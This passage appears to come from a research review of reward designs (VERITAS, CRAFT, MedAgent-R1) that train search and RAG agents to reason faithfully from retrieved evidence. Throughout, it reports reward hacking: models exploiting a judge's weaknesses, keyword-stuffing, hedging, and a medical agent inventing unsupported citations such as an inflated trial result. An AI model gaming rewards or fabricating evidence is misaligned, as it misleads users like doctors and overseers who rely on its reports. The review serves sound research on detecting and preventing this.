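They left the link from thought to search out of the reward because Search-R1 already did well on it. If each score is at most 1, perfect faithfulness adds only 0.07 to the reward, while a correct answer adds 1. Giving up a correct answer for better reasoning would therefore lower the reward, and the faithfulness terms mainly separate attempts with equally good answers. Raising either faithfulness weight above 0.05 reduced accuracy.

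Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller reward model to imitate Claude's verdicts, because asking Claude to judge every thought during training would have been slow and expensive. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's traces and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on most of them. On the 3,000 held-out examples, the reward model agreed with Claude 89.9% of the time.

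They also delayed the faithfulness rewards. The model trained on exact match alone for one full pass through the data, the faithfulness weights then rose gradually over half a pass, and the full reward applied after that. The table shows results for a version that used only exact match and the information-to-thought reward, averaged over seven sets of questions:

| Training | Exact match | Information to thought |
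|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| VERITAS with the delay | 0.447 | 0.697 |
| VERITAS without the delay | 0.433 | 0.766 |

Three more runs with the delay had exact-match scores between 0.442 and 0.446, so the gain over Search-R1 is small but seems repeatable. Adding the thought-to-answer reward did not help. The score for that link had already risen from 0.808 to 0.869 without the reward, and rose to 0.870 with it.

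Zhou and colleagues regard the version without the delay as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to encourage. They suggest that an early faithfulness reward discourages the model from exploring different ways to reason. But this version was as accurate as Search-R1 and had a much higher faithfulness score. It was less accurate on average than the delayed version, but more than half of that gap comes from Bamboogle, a test with only 125 questions, where it got seven fewer right. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions, it beat the delayed version on both accuracy and faithfulness, with a faithfulness score of 0.595, compared with 0.354 with the delay and 0.349 for Search-R1. The model may have been exploiting the reward model, or it may really have been using its passages more. It is impossible to tell which from the faithfulness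 scores, because they come from the reward model itself.

### Rewarding each part of the trace

Liu and colleagues' method, CRAFT, applies to ordinary RAG, where the model receives a fixed set of documents and doesn't search. Some of the documents contain the evidence and the rest are distractors. The model must fill in four fields: a plan that breaks the question into smaller ones, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning, and its answer. Because the model lists its documents before reasoning, it's easier to notice if it later relies on something else.

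An LLM judge, Qwen3 30B, makes four yes-or-no checks:

- Does the reasoning follow the plan?
- Does the reasoning cite only documents on the list, and at least one of them?
- Does the answer follow from the reasoning?
- Do the cited documents support the claims in the reasoning?

The faithfulness reward is the share of checks that the trace passes. The model also earns 1 for a valid format and 1 for an exact answer. The document list scores 1 if it matches the annotators' list exactly, 0.5 if the two partly overlap, and 0 otherwise. All four rewards have equal weight, so the maximum is 4.

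One question asks what type of radio stations played songs by the group that released the album *Holiday Harmony*. Before training, the model listed documents 6 and 7 but then cited document 8, which is about a different group, and answered "Adult Contemporary". The correct answer was "pop/soft rock stations". The trace followed its plan and its answer followed from its reasoning, but it went outside its list and made an unsupported claim, so it passed two of the four checks. If its format was valid and documents 6 and 7 were the right ones, its reward would be

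*R* = 1 (format) + 1 (documents) + 0.5 (faithfulness) + 0 (answer) = 2.5

Answering another question requires identifying the creator of the television series *MacGruder and Loud*, Aaron Spelling, and then finding the average income in his country. The untrained model confused Spelling with someone else and concluded that the creator was English, but then used the American figure and got the right answer. It failed all four checks and listed only one of the three documents that the trained model used. If those three were the right ones, the untrained model's reward would be 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 2.5, the same as for a wrong answer with partly sound reasoning.

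On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three multi-hop benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model improved greatly. Both measures are percentages, and faithfulness here is the share of traces that pass a separate overall verdict from the judge:

| Training | Exact match | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.83 | 58.47 |
| Imitating worked examples | 31.01 | 51.22 |
| All rewards except the judge's | 51.53 | 81.96 |
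| All four rewards | 53.13 | 83.87 |

Rewarding only the answer, the format and the choice of documents produced more than nine-tenths of both gains. Adding the judge's reward helped in all 12 comparisons that Liu and colleagues made with this model, but only by about two points of faithfulness on average, and it increased the training time by 22.6%.

The gains also carried over only partly to unfamiliar material. On questions about news articles from a benchmark outside the training data, faithfulness rose from 19.02% to 48.73%, so more than half of the traces were still unfaithful.

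The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could not learn the full four-field format. Its exact-match scores on the three benchmarks were 0.00%, 0.44% and 1.35%. When Liu and colleagues trained it to give only an answer, it scored 23.87% to 36.70%. A model this small may lack the capacity to learn the format and the task together.

### When the model finds its own evidence

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found in *MedAgent-R1* that rewarding only the answer can make reasoning less faithful. Their seven-billion-parameter agent answers medical questions by searching clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. It then summarizes its evidence in claims that should each cite a search result, and gives an answer. They first trained it to imitate traces that were correct and supported by evidence, then continued with reinforcement learning.

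Outcome rewards raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the fabrication rate rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues define this rate as the share of claims that have no citation or that their citations do not support. It also rose with a 14-billion-parameter model, from 15.2% to 30.5%.

In one example, a patient with diabetes has had a heart attack. The agent trained on outcomes found a guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then claimed that a trial had found a 38% reduction in major cardiovascular events. It had not retrieved the trial, which found a 14% reduction in major events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who trusted the explanation would greatly overestimate the benefit.

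Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to "dual control", meaning that the agent decides both what to retrieve and how to use it. It can recall an answer, run a search that makes the answer look well researched, and fill in the explanation from memory. Rewarding faithfulness alone could create other loopholes. For example, an agent could collect many passages and cite several for each claim, in the hope that one supports it. Their reward therefore has four parts:

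*R* = accuracy × gate + 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × faithfulness − 0.1 × (searches ÷ 8)

An entailment model estimates the probability that each claim's citations support it. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness term is the average score and the gate is 1. If any claim scores 0.7 or lower, faithfulness is −0.5 and the gate is 0, so the agent gets no credit for a correct answer. Relevance is the share of searches that returned something related to the query.

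The trace with the 38% claim contains one search. If the results were relevant, its reward would be 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.0125, or about −0.06, even though its answer was correct. The agent trained with the full reward searched three times, found the trial and correctly reported the reduction in deaths. If its results were relevant and its average support score were 0.9 (an invented number), its reward would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.0375, or about 1.61.

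VERITAS, CRAFT and MedAgent-R1 set very different prices on unfaithful reasoning. The next table assumes that traces are either fully faithful or not faithful at all, and that everything else about them is in order. The MedAgent-R1 column uses the same three searches and support score of 0.9:

| Trace | VERITAS | CRAFT | MedAgent-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, faithful | 1.07 | 4 | 1.61 |
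| Right answer, unfaithful | 1.00 | 3 | −0.09 |
| Wrong answer, faithful | 0.07 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 0 | 2 | −0.09 |

VERITAS rewards faithful and unfaithful correct answers almost equally. CRAFT gives faithfulness and correctness equal weight in its reward. MedAgent-R1 gives an unfaithful trace the same low reward whether its answer is right or wrong.

With its full reward, MedAgent-R1 had a fabrication rate of 4.7% and an accuracy of 75.1%. Removing only the gate raised the fabrication rate to 12.8%, and removing the faithfulness term as well raised it to 28.5%.

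Chen and colleagues also measured evidence sensitivity directly, by replacing the agent's search results with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell 16.6 points for the agent trained with the full reward but only 5.2 points for the one trained on outcomes, which must have been answering largely from memory. This is better evidence than a count of supported claims because it shows that the retrieved text affected the answers.

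Outcome rewards didn't have this effect in CRAFT. Liu and colleagues trained one version to output only a reasoning field and an answer field, and rewarded it only for format and answers. Its faithfulness rose by about five points on two benchmarks and fell by less than one on the third. The difference is consistent with dual control, since CRAFT's documents are fixed. But the questions also differ. Most of the medical questions were multiple-choice and covered standard knowledge that a model may remember, while CRAFT's multi-hop questions are harder to answer without the documents. Training the medical agent on fixed evidence would show which explanation is right.

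### Does faithfulness cost accuracy?

At moderate weights, faithfulness rewards did not reduce accuracy in any of these experiments. The next table gives accuracy and faithfulness in percent, with MuSiQue results for CRAFT. The three systems measure faithfulness differently, so only comparisons within a system are meaningful. For MedAgent-R1, faithfulness is the share of claims that are supported by their citations.

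| System and reward | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, answers only | 43.1 | 60.8 |
| VERITAS, with the delay | 44.7 | 69.7 |
| CRAFT, without the judge | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| CRAFT, with the judge | 53.1 | 83.9 |
| MedAgent-R1, answers only | 74.6 | 68.2 |
| MedAgent-R1, full reward | 75.1 | 95.3 |

The accuracy gains are small, and MedAgent-R1's is not much larger than the variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that faithfulness did not reduce accuracy here, rather than that it improved it.

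When Chen and colleagues raised the weight on faithfulness from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy fell by about one point and the agent began to hedge. Vague claims are easier to support than specific ones, so hedging is a natural way to earn this reward. They found no sign of hedging at a weight of 0.5, where the agent mentioned 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence, compared with 2.1 for the agent trained on outcomes.

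A larger drawback appears when retrieval fails. With unrelated search results, MedAgent-R1 answered 58.5% of questions correctly, compared with 69.4% for the agent trained on outcomes. When the searches returned nothing, the scores were 54.6% and 67.8%. The training that made the agent depend on its evidence also made it less accurate without good evidence. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for a medical tool, especially if the agent reports that it found nothing useful, because a doctor can check a cited claim but not one the model recalled from memory. Still, accuracy tests that use a good document collection don't reveal this drawback.

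None of these experiments used passages that were relevant but false. A model that has learned to follow its evidence would probably adopt more errors from false passages, as in the earlier experiments with misleading ones.

### When the same judge trains and tests

If a judge has a weakness, a model can learn to exploit it over thousands of training attempts, and the same judge will then report an improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a simple case from a system that automatically rewrites prompts. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the system had the model open every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. The score rose, but the explanations were no better. That system did not train a model's weights, but reinforcement learning creates the same incentive.

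CRAFT's smallest model may have learned a similar shortcut. In two of the simpler formats, the judge rated 84% to 92% of its traces faithful, but none of its answers was an exact match. A model that reasons consistently from documents can miss some answers, but it wouldn't miss all of them, so this one had probably learned to write text that passed the checks without addressing the question. A faithfulness score therefore means little without an accuracy score.

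VERITAS is the most exposed to this problem. Zhou and colleagues used the same reward model to train the agents and to measure their improvement from 0.608 to 0.697. They argue that their evaluation isn't circular because a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the original agents, but this applies only to the diagnosis, not to the gains from training. The judge's prompt is also loosely worded, which makes the reward easy to exploit. An agent could earn the reward by mentioning the search results in every thought, even if it misread them.

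Their human check doesn't resolve this. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples, and the reward model's labels matched on 91. This shows that the reward model handled ordinary traces well, but the examples came from Search-R1 before any training with the faithfulness reward. The check therefore didn't test whether the reward model would stay reliable once a model had learned to get high scores from it.

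The human check of CRAFT is stronger, because two annotators examined 500 MuSiQue traces from the trained model. The table shows how often the judge and the annotators passed each check, in percent:

| Check | Judge passed | Annotators passed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning follows the plan | 81.6 | 81.4 | 94.2 |
| Citations stay within the list | 80.6 | 77.4 | 90.0 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 83.8 | 84.0 | 96.2 |
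| Documents support the claims | 80.0 | 78.4 | 91.6 |

The judge passed at most about three percentage points more traces than the annotators did. The gap would have been much larger if the model had learned to fool the judge on a large scale. However, the headline faithfulness figure of 83.87% looks slightly too high. It comes from the judge's overall verdict, which the annotators did not check. By their labels, at most 77.4% of the traces could have passed all four checks. The annotators also did not label traces from before training, so the estimated size of the improvement depends on the judge alone.

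MedAgent-R1 has the best safeguard because it used a small entailment model to provide the reward and a different model, GPT-5.5, to measure the fabrication rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the measurement and found rates of 32.5% for the agent trained on outcomes and 5.2% for the full version, close to GPT-5.5's 31.8% and 4.7%.

Two physicians also judged 300 cited claims, half from each agent, and found 29.9% unsupported for the agent trained on outcomes and 5.2% for the full version. Both rates should be higher than in an ordinary sample, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected. But the gap between the agents is too large to be an artefact of one judge. In a separate blind comparison of 200 examples, physicians rated the full version's use of evidence at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the agent trained on outcomes.

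### A reward without a judge

*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) proposes a reward that needs no judge. Like VERITAS, it starts from the problem that existing rewards don't test whether an agent's reasoning depends on what it has just retrieved. An agent may search mainly to confirm a guess from its parametric knowledge. For each step after a search, the method compares how likely the model is to write that step with the evidence visible and with it masked. It rewards steps that the evidence made more likely.

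This resembles the test that removes a cited passage, but it serves as a training signal. An agent can't earn the reward just by using phrases that a judge scores highly, because the reward is computed from the agent's own probabilities. However, like the detectors that use a model's internal activity, the reward measures whether a passage influenced a step, not whether the passage supports it. Masking the passage would make the misread date in the bridge trace, 1931, much less likely, so the mistake could earn as much as a correct reading. As in the removal test, a true and supported step that the model already knew would score low. The reward therefore encourages sensitivity to evidence, but a check for support is still needed to show that the model read the evidence correctly.
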